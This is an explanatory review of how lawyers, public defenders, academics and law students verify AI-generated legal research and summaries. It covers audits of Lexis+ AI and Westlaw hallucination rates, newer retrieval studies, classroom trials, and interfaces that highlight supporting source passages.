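The researchers did not build or test such a system. Sign-off is the requirement most likely to fall short in practice, because a lawyer can confirm something without reading it. One lawyer wanted the system to mark information from an official website as, for example, 99% credible, so that she could concentrate on the rest. That figure would reflect the website's credibility, but the AI could still have misread the site.

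### More experienced lawyers

In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals from several countries. The participants had worked in the profession for an average of 16.5 years, which helps balance the junior sample. Twenty of them used commercial AI assistants.

These participants also checked AI output by hand, and they worried more explicitly about omissions. One said the risk of hallucination made a full skim of the document "unavoidable". Another objected to AI summaries because "I don't know what got left out". A third distrusted answers about contracts with several sets of dates or many routes to termination, where a simple question can produce the wrong answer.

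To deal with this, some read the document first and used AI afterwards to confirm their understanding, so a bad summary could not shape their first reading. Others tested a tool before adopting it by asking questions they already knew the answers to, or by comparing its output with earlier work. Such a test gives the lawyer some idea of the tool's error rate, which the cost-benefit rule requires and most users can only guess, but it is little help in estimating the error rate on questions unlike those in the test.

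Some participants were less wary. One considered AI the only way to double-check work "with no bias". A few said they wouldn't rule out AI for any task, provided a human supplied the context and oversaw the result.

Lawyers can check AI answers with the methods they already use to review one another's work. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) asked four lawyers, all qualified for five years or less, how they review another lawyer's output. One compares each sentence of an answer with the relevant part of the contract. Another lists what the answer should contain, so if the contract has five exceptions, all five must appear. A third checks whether the answer addresses the question, clicks through the citations and then looks for relevant material elsewhere in the contract. That final search is manageable because it covers only the contract, while a search for a missing precedent has no such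 limit.

### Public defenders

American public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, often with very little time for each client. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) began interviewing defenders in March 2025. A year later, they had spoken to 17 people, of whom 16 were current or former defenders and one was an investigator.

Nine of the 17 found AI output unhelpful or unreliable. One described a recurrent problem with the AI assistants in Westlaw and Lexis. If a lawyer asks whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the assistant might answer that the courts are split, explain when one court would accept it, and cite a case. The case is real, but the lawyer reads it and finds that "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says". Another defender asked about ordering a mistrial because of conduct after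 the trial. The AI cited a decision in which the defendant's first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision concerned a later trial and did not address the question.

The judges in *Farris* found the same kind of error, but these defenders had read the cases. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* reports that the New Jersey public defender's office ran its own trial of language models and also found that they missed legal nuance and gave incomplete answers.

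All 17 participants said that a human must verify what AI produces. However, 59% had never used AI in their professional work, so many were describing what they would do or what lawyers ought to do. One thought regulation would be necessary because lawyers short of time would be tempted to accept AI output without checking it.

Almost all participants wanted AI to help with evidence, especially the hours of police video and recorded phone calls in a typical case. Participants described checking an AI transcript by searching it for a keyword, then playing the original recording at that moment to confirm the words. This works well for catching words that the software got wrong, but not for finding a crucial sentence that it left out, because the search will not lead there. Some participants would therefore still watch the recordings themselves, particularly as a case progressed.

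Cheong and colleagues use this example to criticise the standard advice that attorneys must verify all AI output. Checking the citations in a motion might take two hours. Checking whether AI has flagged every important event in 200 hours of video would mean watching all of it, which would take five 40-hour weeks. The advice is sound for the motion, but following it for the video would remove the reason for using AI.

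### Researchers writing literature reviews

Academic researchers face a similar problem with references. *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight researchers who use AI in their writing, half of them computer scientists. The participants said they verify references by hand. One, a biologist, copies each title ChatGPT suggests into Google Scholar or an ordinary search engine to see whether the paper exists. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," the biologist said.

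Their work includes three rounds of checking. After the AI suggests papers, the researcher confirms that they exist and are relevant. After it summarises them, the researcher compares each summary with the paper. The researcher checks the citations again after the AI has drafted or polished the text, because rewriting can move a citation from one claim to another or subtly change the claim it supports. The lawyers in *Leiske* had used AI to revise a brief, so checking the citations only before the revision would have missed any errors it introduced.

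Researchers struggle to keep track of which sentences have passed their checks. They often open separate chats so that earlier paragraphs do not influence new ones, and they have no lasting record of which outputs they verified or how. Nogueira and colleagues propose a system that links each statement to its original passage, keeps a history of revisions and warns the author when the meaning drifts. They also want a language model to judge whether citations and summaries are accurate, even though their participants insisted on checking for themselves.

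### How many people say they always check

Checking seems less universal in the survey by Ryser and colleagues than in the interviews. Between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025, 38% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they always verify its output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The 192 participants were not a sample of professionals. The researchers recruited them through their university, LinkedIn and email. About a quarter were students, and two thirds used a free version of the chatbot.

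A quarter of participants said they checked more carefully when an error would have worse consequences, as the cost-benefit rule implies they should. Others decided whether to check by how an answer looked. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." This saves effort but misses well-structured, convincing errors like those that troubled the lawyers in the study by Han and colleagues.

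Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In a smaller survey, only 11% never check, but 62% either never check or check only selectively. The two results nearly agree if the global study counted anyone who sometimes relies on unchecked output.

*Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (Legal Cheek, 2026) reports a recruitment firm's survey of more than 250 legal professionals. Of these, 67% had needed to override or correct AI output, so they evidently caught some errors, but the survey cannot show how many they missed.

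### Testing the accounts

Surveys that rely on memory cannot measure how many errors people miss, because nobody can report an error they failed to notice. Interviews are good evidence of the order in which people check, the sources they accept as authoritative and the errors they have caught, but weaker evidence of how often people follow the procedure they describe. Lawyers have a particular reason to overstate how often they check, since admitting to an unchecked filing means admitting to a breach of duty.

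Participants may overstate how much they check. Some told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified ChatGPT's output, but also that they accepted its summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues recommend comparing survey answers with chat logs, and Han and colleagues recommend observing lawyers at work, but neither group did this in its own study.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of academic researchers with an audit of published papers. The survey had 94 valid responses. In it, 86.7% reported verifying, but 41.5% admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. Among those who used AI, 17.3% cited papers it had suggested without reading them. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated how carefully they check. The answers do not strictly conflict, though, because someone can confirm that a paper exists and still copy its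 reference entry without checking the details.

The audit covered 2.2 million citations in 56,381 computer science papers from 2020 to 2025. Software searched for each cited title, and people reviewed the 2,530 citations it flagged. They confirmed that 739 were invalid, or about one in 3,000 of all the citations covered. These appeared in 604 papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. AI may have caused the rise, but the audit cannot show that it did.

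These low figures could mean that many authors check at least whether a source exists, or that authors rarely check but their references were mostly right to begin with. The audit did not test whether cited papers support the claims they were cited for, and it did not match survey answers to the respondents' own papers.

Sixteen papers cite a paper on a machine-learning method called AugMix by the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website for reviewing papers, supplied that title, so the error did not require AI. The authors apparently copied the title, from the button or from one another, without comparing it with the paper itself.

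Online posts also show how people check AI answers, although only among the public. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about AI and legal problems. In about 30 posts, or 19.6%, the user had asked an AI and then brought its answer to Reddit for comment. These posts are themselves checks, so the evidence does not rely on memory, but people who ask strangers for a second opinion are unlikely to be typical. In another 15 posts, users said they had compared several chatbots, and one described making the models "argue with each other". Disagreement between chatbots can expose an error, but agreement is weaker evidence, since models that learned from similar text may share a mistake.

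Logs of the citations lawyers open could test one step of the procedure, though a lawyer can open a case without reading it. In a few cases, court files already make it possible to compare what a lawyer reported doing with the result. In *Farris*, Howe said he spent six hours on the draft, but the brief still contained three false quotations.

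## Legal research assistants that link to their sources

The public defender used the AI assistants in Westlaw and Lexis and kept finding that they cited real cases for statements the cases did not contain. Unlike the version of ChatGPT used in *Mata*, these assistants search a legal database before they answer and link to what they find.

### How the assistants produce an answer

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), an audit of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, describes how these assistants work. The assistant first looks for documents that resemble the question. It may match keywords or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The language model then draws on those documents to answer.

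The search can retrieve the wrong source before the model starts writing. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's assistant in 2024, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case from Virginia. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. The model then credited Wilgarten with an opinion that Judge Brinkema had written. Legal sources can also be irrelevant even when their wording closely matches the question. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

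Next to the links, the products show signals from a citator (Shepard's in Lexis, KeyCite in Westlaw). A signal describes the linked case, which may not be the case that the answer depends on. In one test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so it appeared with a positive signal.

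Westlaw's assistant often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after drafting the answer and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. If so, keeping overruled cases out of the citations also left the statements most likely to be false without a link to their source.

### What the vendors say their products show

Both companies have developed their products considerably since then. The descriptions below come from the vendors and don't include figures for how many errors the features help lawyers catch. *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It* (Colbert, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal as of May 2026. *3 Ways the New “Source Link” Feature in LexisNexis Protégé Builds Trust* (Varshney, 2025) describes one feature of Protégé, LexisNexis's current assistant.

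| Feature | What the vendor says it does | What the lawyer still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoCounsel: visible research steps | Shows the research as it runs and lets the lawyer make it more specific | Notice a line of research that the system never tried |
| CoCounsel: KeyCite flags | Flags cases overruled in part and proposed amendments to statutes | Decide whether the change affects the point at issue |
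| CoCounsel: citation ledger | Tracks every source and confirms that the AI read it | Find out whether the AI described it correctly |
| CoCounsel: Verify, launched in February 2026 | Shows every statement in a research report alongside relevant source passages | Judge whether the passage supports the statement, and whether the rest of the source changes its meaning |
| CoCounsel: Litigation Document Analyzer | Identifies possible misstatements of law throughout a brief | Assess each warning and look for misstatements without one |
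| Protégé: Source Link | Opens an uploaded document at the passage behind a statement | Judge whether the passage supports the statement, and research anything outside the uploaded files |

Varshney describes Source Link only for documents the lawyer has uploaded, such as pleadings and internal memos, so it would not help with a published decision like *Marlow*. Verify connects each conclusion to the text it is based on, which is closer to what the lawyers interviewed by Han and colleagues wanted.

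Varshney writes that lawyers can validate conclusions "in seconds". Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* makes a similar claim for Vincent AI, a competing assistant that Clio now sells. But Clio also warns that when an assistant uses retrieval, the main risk shifts from invented authorities to real ones that the answer mischaracterises or misapplies.

Authoritative legal sources help prevent errors, but they are not enough. Colbert blames errors on tools that draw on web content instead of such sources, yet the brief in *Farris* came from CoCounsel, and Westlaw's assistant made many mistakes in the 2024 audit while drawing on Westlaw's own database.

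### The 2024 audit of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues ran the audit that the Sixth Circuit cited in *Farris*. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 questions to three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches Thomson Reuters's practice guides instead of cases. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not select the ones that had produced errors.

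Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

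The researchers graded correctness separately from groundedness, which is close to what earlier sections called citation support. For example, an answer stating that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was ungrounded or the system had declined to answer. To check the grading, another assessor regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

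| Product, as tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. Ask Practical Law AI does about as well as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column mostly because it so often gave incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for each of the other two tools, whose rates were not significantly better than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were longer, so they contained more statements that could be wrong and that a lawyer would have to check.

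One of Westlaw's errors concerned *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court case on how much a person convicted of mortgage fraud must repay. Westlaw's assistant cited *Robers* as establishing that a lender recovers part of the loan money when it takes back the collateral. The Court had held the opposite. Checking only that the case was real and on topic would not have revealed the error.

A feature like Verify, which puts the cited passage beside the statement, should make some errors easy to catch. For example, Westlaw's assistant wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited describes an announcement by Linden, the defendant.

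In other cases the passage might wrongly reassure the reader. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, a decision that describes the law but strikes it down. A link to that description would seem to confirm the answer, and the lawyer would have to read on to learn that the law was no longer in force.

The researchers also looked for the causes of each error, and an error could have several. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning mistakes contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. The cause probably affects how a lawyer can catch the error. If the assistant found the right case but misread it, reading the linked case is enough. If it found the wrong case, reading that case may reveal a problem, but the lawyer needs a new search to get the right answer.

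### The vendors' objections

Much of the disagreement was over what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and one Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Under that definition, a link to a real case cannot be a hallucination, even if the answer misstates what the case says. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would then be hallucination-free. When LexisNexis released a new version later in 2024, which the audit did not cover, it wrote that its promise was "not perfection", but it still described all linked citations as free of hallucinations.

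Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant and granted it only after the researchers had published their first results.

Clio objects that the rates of 17% to 33% come from challenging questions, and that errors are much rarer in routine drafting, summarising and extraction. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are not a representative sample of what lawyers ask. Only the vendors know what lawyers typically ask. The researchers chose hard questions because legal research matters most for those, and because vendors had claimed that retrieval solved the problem. So 17% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a lawyer's next answer is wrong, even for the 2024 product. The results are still enough to refute claims that the tools avoided hallucinations, since that does not require a representative sample.

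### A 2026 study with newer models

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested newer models, though not the commercial products. They evaluated eight systems built for research, each combining one of four language models with either BM25, a search method that matches words, or E5, which compares embeddings. The strongest model was GPT-5, from 2025. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

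The evaluation split each answer into factual claims and labelled a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. GPT-5 with BM25 had at least one such claim in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. The worst results, 48.3% and 45.8%, came from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B.

These figures don't show whether legal AI has improved since 2024, because the law, the questions and the grading were all different, and a single unsupported claim was enough to count against an answer. Das and colleagues also leave expert review of the labels to future work. But in their study, putting a newer model into a retrieval system did not eliminate unsupported statements.

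It also shows that the length of an answer affects checking, because each extra claim is another chance for an error. On average, GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer and hallucinated only 1.5% of them. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, about 24% of answers would contain an error, close to the 20.1% observed. Mixtral-8x7B with E5 had a claim error rate about three times as high, 4.7%, but made only six claims per answer, so a similar share of its answers (21.5%) contained an error.

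The two systems would therefore look equally reliable to someone counting bad answers, but checking every claim would take three times as long with GPT-5. The paper's counts imply that about one in every 52 of GPT-5's claims is hallucinated, and human inspectors tend to miss targets that rare.

Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. The results only partly support their conclusion that the main patterns held. Llama again did badly overall, but GPT-5 with BM25, the best system on the original civil code questions, now had a hallucinated claim in 33.8% of its civil code answers. The older GPT-4 with E5 did best, with hallucinated claims in 4.2% of its GDPR answers and 8.5% of its civil code answers. A firm that compares tools on one set of questions could easily choose a different tool if it used another set.

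The study also has a stricter measure, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. The broader rate should include these claims, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on the original civil code questions, the strict rate is 16.6%, double the broader rate. The two measures evidently use different labels, so the strict figures are hard to interpret.

Questions with a false premise also caused trouble. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not, and many of the systems built an answer on that premise. GPT-5 with BM25 made hallucinated claims in 30.8% of its answers to the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32.3% of its answers to those about the civil code. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant had handled such questions well in 2024, under grading that also gave credit for reporting that no relevant source existed.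 Citations offer little protection against this error because a lawyer who starts with the wrong assumption may read the sources with it in mind.

### Law students with a retrieval tool

An audit measures the errors in a tool's answers, but researchers have to give the tool to people to find out how many of those errors end up in finished work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave GPT-4 to law students. The students worked much faster, but their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

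In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) followed with a randomised trial of newer tools. Upper-level law students completed six tasks of the kind junior lawyers do, using Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. The 2024 version of Vincent AI retrieved legal sources and linked to them. The o1-preview model had no legal database but used extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Two law firms and the two law schools involved paid for the study, and the vendors supplied the tools free.

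The published paper reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives more detail from the working paper, which studied 127 students. In five tasks, Vincent AI cut completion time by 14% to 37%, and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. Quality rose in four tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Neither tool improved the drafting of a non-disclosure agreement.

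Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Accuracy improved most clearly when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document supplied with the task. If work is better written but no more accurate, a supervising lawyer could miss its errors, since some people check an answer only when it looks wrong.

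The researchers also counted the hallucinations left in the students' work. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from the company that then owned Vincent AI, quotes the working paper's totals: 3 with Vincent AI, 4 with no AI and 11 with o1-preview. The difference between 3 and 4 is too small to support the release's claim that Vincent AI hallucinates "even less than human researchers". Even the gap between 3 and 11 is fairly weak evidence. If the two groups handed in equal numbers of assignments and the errors were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

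The more important limitation is that these totals depend on both how many errors the tool made and how many the students caught. Three false statements would remain if Vincent AI gave its users three and they caught none, or if it gave them 30 and they caught 27. The error detection rate would be 0% in the first case and 90% in the second. Calculating that rate would require a record of what each tool wrote before the students edited it.

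For the same reason, the trial cannot show that linked sources helped students check. Vincent AI may have made fewer errors to begin with, or its links may have made errors easier to find. Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts, which o1-preview did not. The result is still useful to a firm choosing between the 2024 versions of the two tools, because the firm cares about the errors that remain, but it is much less useful for deciding which feature to copy.

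### AI from the start or only at the end

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, April 2026) examines whether lawyers understand sources less well when they let AI read them first. About 100 upper-level students at the University of Minnesota took part in autumn 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the instructions for the study's four stages, which all dealt with restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands.

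1. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo that combined them into a single legal rule. Half used Gemini and half worked without AI.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. They had 60 minutes to apply the rule to a new client's situation. Nobody had AI, but students could consult their own first memo.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise the second memo in 20 minutes.

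Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the students who had AI from the start uploaded the sources and asked Gemini for the rule. Their instructions were then to read the sources themselves, check Gemini's answer against them and ask about anything unclear. The researchers wanted to imitate how a junior lawyer should use a research assistant in Westlaw or Lexis, but gave everyone the same five sources.

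The AI group did better after it lost access to Gemini, although the researchers had predicted it would do worse. According to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, students with AI improved their work on the first memo by 50% to 70% and finished it sooner. The researchers found no loss of comprehension, and the AI group also wrote better memos in the third stage, but that advantage disappeared when they controlled for the quality of the first memo.

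Schwarcz concludes that AI helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over. That is plausible, but the students also had their first memos in front of them, so the AI group may have benefited from having better notes. The closed-book questions test more directly what students had learned. Those results support the finding that AI did no harm more strongly than the idea that it strengthened independent reasoning.

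The trial also doesn't show whether the students checked Gemini's work as instructed. It mainly measured the quality of the memos, and Gemini worked from only five supplied documents. If Gemini described the rule correctly, a student who compared none of its sentences with the sources could have received the same mark as one who compared them all. To measure error detection, the trial would have needed known errors in Gemini's output and a count of how many the students corrected.

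The results also don't show what students do without such instructions. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, of whom 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Perhaps the experience taught them to check more, but people who check more also find more fabrications.

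In the final stage of the Minnesota trial, weaker memos tended to improve, while many of the strongest got slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students, with only 20 minutes left, deferred too much to Gemini. In his experience, AI revisions can subtly make the wording less precise, and writers easily miss this because they already know what they meant. Links to sources would not reveal such a change, so the writer would have to compare the revised text with the original draft.

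Some of this pattern could have appeared without AI. Marks always depend partly on luck, so the highest-scoring memos would tend to score lower on a second marking and the lowest-scoring ones higher. Every student revised with Gemini, so the trial had no group revising by hand and could not measure how much of the decline was due to the AI.

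## Source passages highlighted in legal summaries

When an AI answer links to a forty-page judgment, the lawyer still has to find the right paragraph. The obvious remedy is to highlight it, which researchers were trying on court documents before ChatGPT existed. Most of this work concerns summaries of one long document, so the reader does not have to search other documents.

### Two kinds of highlighting at Thomson Reuters

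Editors at Thomson Reuters, who are trained lawyers, read new court cases of 10 to 100 pages and write short summaries of what the plaintiffs allege. *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that took over writing the first drafts. The model was far simpler than today's chatbots, and the company trained it on 800,000 cases and the editors' own summaries. In a blind comparison, editors judged about 75% of its summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those their colleagues had written. An editor therefore reviewed every draft, which meant going through the whole case because nothing showed which parts the summary came from.

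The researchers tried two ways of showing this. One, attention highlights, used weights from the model itself. For each word of the summary, the model gave every word of the case a weight that roughly indicates how much the model drew on it. The researchers averaged these weights over the whole summary, smoothed them across five words at a time, and displayed them as shades of blue, which produced a heat map over much of the document.

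The source highlights were chosen by a formula that compared the finished summary with the case and picked the case sentences that shared the most two-word sequences with the summary. The formula did not use the model's internal workings. The chosen sentences were highlighted in a single shade of blue.

Only two editors took part, both with more than ten years' experience with the editing software. In the first round, each reviewed 22 cases, 11 with attention highlights and 11 without. Each case was reviewed once with highlights and once without, by different editors. Three weeks later, they repeated the process for source highlights with 22 new cases.

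| Median review time in seconds | Both editors | Editor 1 | Editor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1: attention highlights | 82.9 | 73.3 | 83.5 |
| Round 1: no highlights | 148.0 | 131.7 | 170.7 |
| Round 2: source highlights | 117.9 | 117.0 | 129.5 |
| Round 2: no highlights | 119.5 | 72.2 | 128.0 |

The time saved with attention highlights was statistically significant, but the sample was 22 cases rather than 22 people. Without any highlights, Editor 1 took 131.7 seconds per case in the first round and 72.2 in the second, which is as fast as with attention highlights. Practice or easier cases could therefore matter as much as the highlighting.

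Both editors preferred either kind of highlighting to none and strongly preferred attention highlights. They agreed that they trusted the summaries with attention highlights and were neutral about trusting those with source highlights. The heat map gave them the impression that the system had processed the whole case. One editor said that with a single highlighted section, it "doesn't feel like I've done my full job as a reviewer".

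Norkute and colleagues did not measure error detection, and they left the number and quality of the edits to future work. A shorter review could therefore mean that the editors found the right passage sooner or that they checked less, and the slower reviews may have been better. The researchers think trust explains some of the speed, because editors with source highlights felt they had to check both the highlight and the summary.

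One editor saw no injuries in the highlighted text and felt confident that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". That inference is risky because if the model misses the injuries, they will probably be absent from both the summary and the heat map. The model also processed only the first 4,800 words of a case (about 16 pages at 300 words a page), so nothing after that point was highlighted.

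The heat map did help the editor notice and correct one serious error. The summary described an insurance case as a car accident case, but the highlighted text was mostly relevant.

### What the model used and what supports the statement

Norkute and colleagues conclude that highlights should represent the model's decision-making as closely as possible and match how reviewers already think about the task. But the text a model used may not support what it wrote. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe this distinction with two terms from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). Contributive attribution finds the passages that caused a model to write a statement, while corroborative attribution finds passages that support the statement, whichever model wrote it.

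Suppose page 3 of a complaint reads: "After the collision on 3 May, Harbour Mutual refused to pay for the repairs." The AI writes in its summary that the plaintiff is suing over injuries from a collision on 3 May. Contributive highlighting would mark the passage on page 3 because it led the model to that statement. Corroborative highlighting should mark nothing, because the complaint never mentions injuries.

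Conversely, contributive highlighting can leave a supporting passage unmarked. The summary might correctly add that state law gives insurers thirty days to respond, a rule the model learned in training. The highlighting would then mark nothing, even if page 9 of the complaint cites the same rule.

A reviewer who reads page 3 carefully will see the misreading, but a hurried one may see the collision and the date, take the highlight as proof and move on. An interface should therefore tell the user whether a highlight marks a passage the model used or one that supports the statement. It could also show both, since a passage that the model used but that does not support the statement is a warning sign. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that giving a language model the passages it had used made it much better at verifying its own statements.

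The Thomson Reuters source highlights were only a crude attempt to find support, because they matched words. For example, "the insurer did inspect the van" shares four of its five pairs of adjacent words with "the insurer did not inspect the van", which means the opposite.

Attention is also a less direct guide to what a modern model used. ContextCite finds this out by deleting random sets of sentences from the document and measuring how the probability of the statement changes. This is reliable but slow, and reading the attention weights would take much less computation. However, a current language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and a plain average over them can be quite inaccurate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) examined three heads in a small model answering a question about field goals. One focused on the distances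 of the kicks and the other two on seemingly unrelated text. Learning how much to rely on each head worked about as well as repeated deletion. The editors liked a heat map from a 2021 system, but that is weak evidence for averaging attention in a newer one.

There is better evidence on how well readers detect errors when highlights show the supporting text, although it comes from lay readers and medical notes. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise patients' notes and link each phrase of the summary to the matching words in the note. Hovering over a phrase highlighted its source. The researchers analysed results from 20 people, who answered questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 errors. With the links, 70% of answers were correct, compared with 12.5% when the same kind of summary and note appeared side by side without them. Readers with the links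 were also faster, at 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9, but no more confident.

That is a very large effect, but the conditions were favourable. A typical note had only 300 words, and each question directed the reader to the part of the summary with the error. A lawyer with a hundred-page transcript has no such question to start from. Medical experts also checked 159 of the links and found that 12 were wrong and only 129 were completely correct.

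### Deposition summaries broken into facts

A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for checking a summary in both directions, from the summary to the transcript and back.

1. A language model goes through the transcript and writes out each key fact as a self-contained sentence, with the page and line numbers where the supporting testimony starts and ends.
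2. A model compares each fact with the summary and scores it 2 if it is fully present, 1 if it is partly present and 0 if it is missing. It also identifies the matching words and any part of the fact that the summary lacks.
3. The interface lists the missing and partly missing facts, and the lawyer chooses which to add.
4. The model judges each citation in the summary on three points: whether it is accurate, whether it covers the statement and whether it is sufficient to support it.
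5. The lawyer opens the highlighted testimony and makes any changes. The system only suggests them.

The prototype can also show two summaries side by side. It marks shared facts in green and facts that appear in only one summary in blue or yellow, and it lists facts missing from both.

In the researchers' example, a summary refers to a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited testimony contains the $10 million figure but does not specify life insurance. A reader checking the number would find it and might stop there, even though life and liability policies pay out for different events. The prototype correctly marks the citation as insufficient, but it also marks it as accurate and covered, and those two reassuring labels could easily hide the problem. A single warning that the testimony does not mention life insurance would be clearer.

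Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype with users or report how often its warnings are correct. They ran it on nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku to evaluate them. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably make better judgements. The researchers argue that highlighting alone leaves the user to find the correction. They also cite the Thomson Reuters study as showing that highlights significantly improved trust and editing time for legal experts, but that evidence comes from only two editors.

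### JudgmentLens

The most recent of these interfaces is for people without legal training. For *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 34 people in China who had been through legal proceedings and interviewed six of them. One interviewee had gone through labour arbitration without a lawyer and wanted any AI interpretation to "pinpoint the exact line in the original judgment text".

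JudgmentLens uses DeepSeek models to reorganise a judgment into linked views, including a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table of the evidence. Selecting an item opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph, with the surrounding text still visible. Users can also ask questions and get answers with the same kind of links. The evidence table separates what a party submitted from what the court accepted. In one theft case, it shows that the court rejected an appraisal of the stolen cable's price and gives the reason.

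Sixteen people with no legal education each read one 14-page theft judgment in JudgmentLens and another as an ordinary PDF, then answered five questions. They took 10.4 minutes on average with JudgmentLens and 14.7 with the PDF. They also reported a lower workload and better understanding with JudgmentLens. They scored 8.8 out of 10 with JudgmentLens and 7.8 with the PDF, but that difference could be due to chance.

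The experiment did not test whether participants could detect errors, because the researchers had checked the generated material against the judgments beforehand and planted no errors. It also compared the whole system with a bare PDF, so it did not isolate the effect of the source links. Participants understood the purpose of the links. One said they would definitely return to the judgment to understand why the court had ruled as it did. Another complained that a link could open several related passages and that they then had to read them all.

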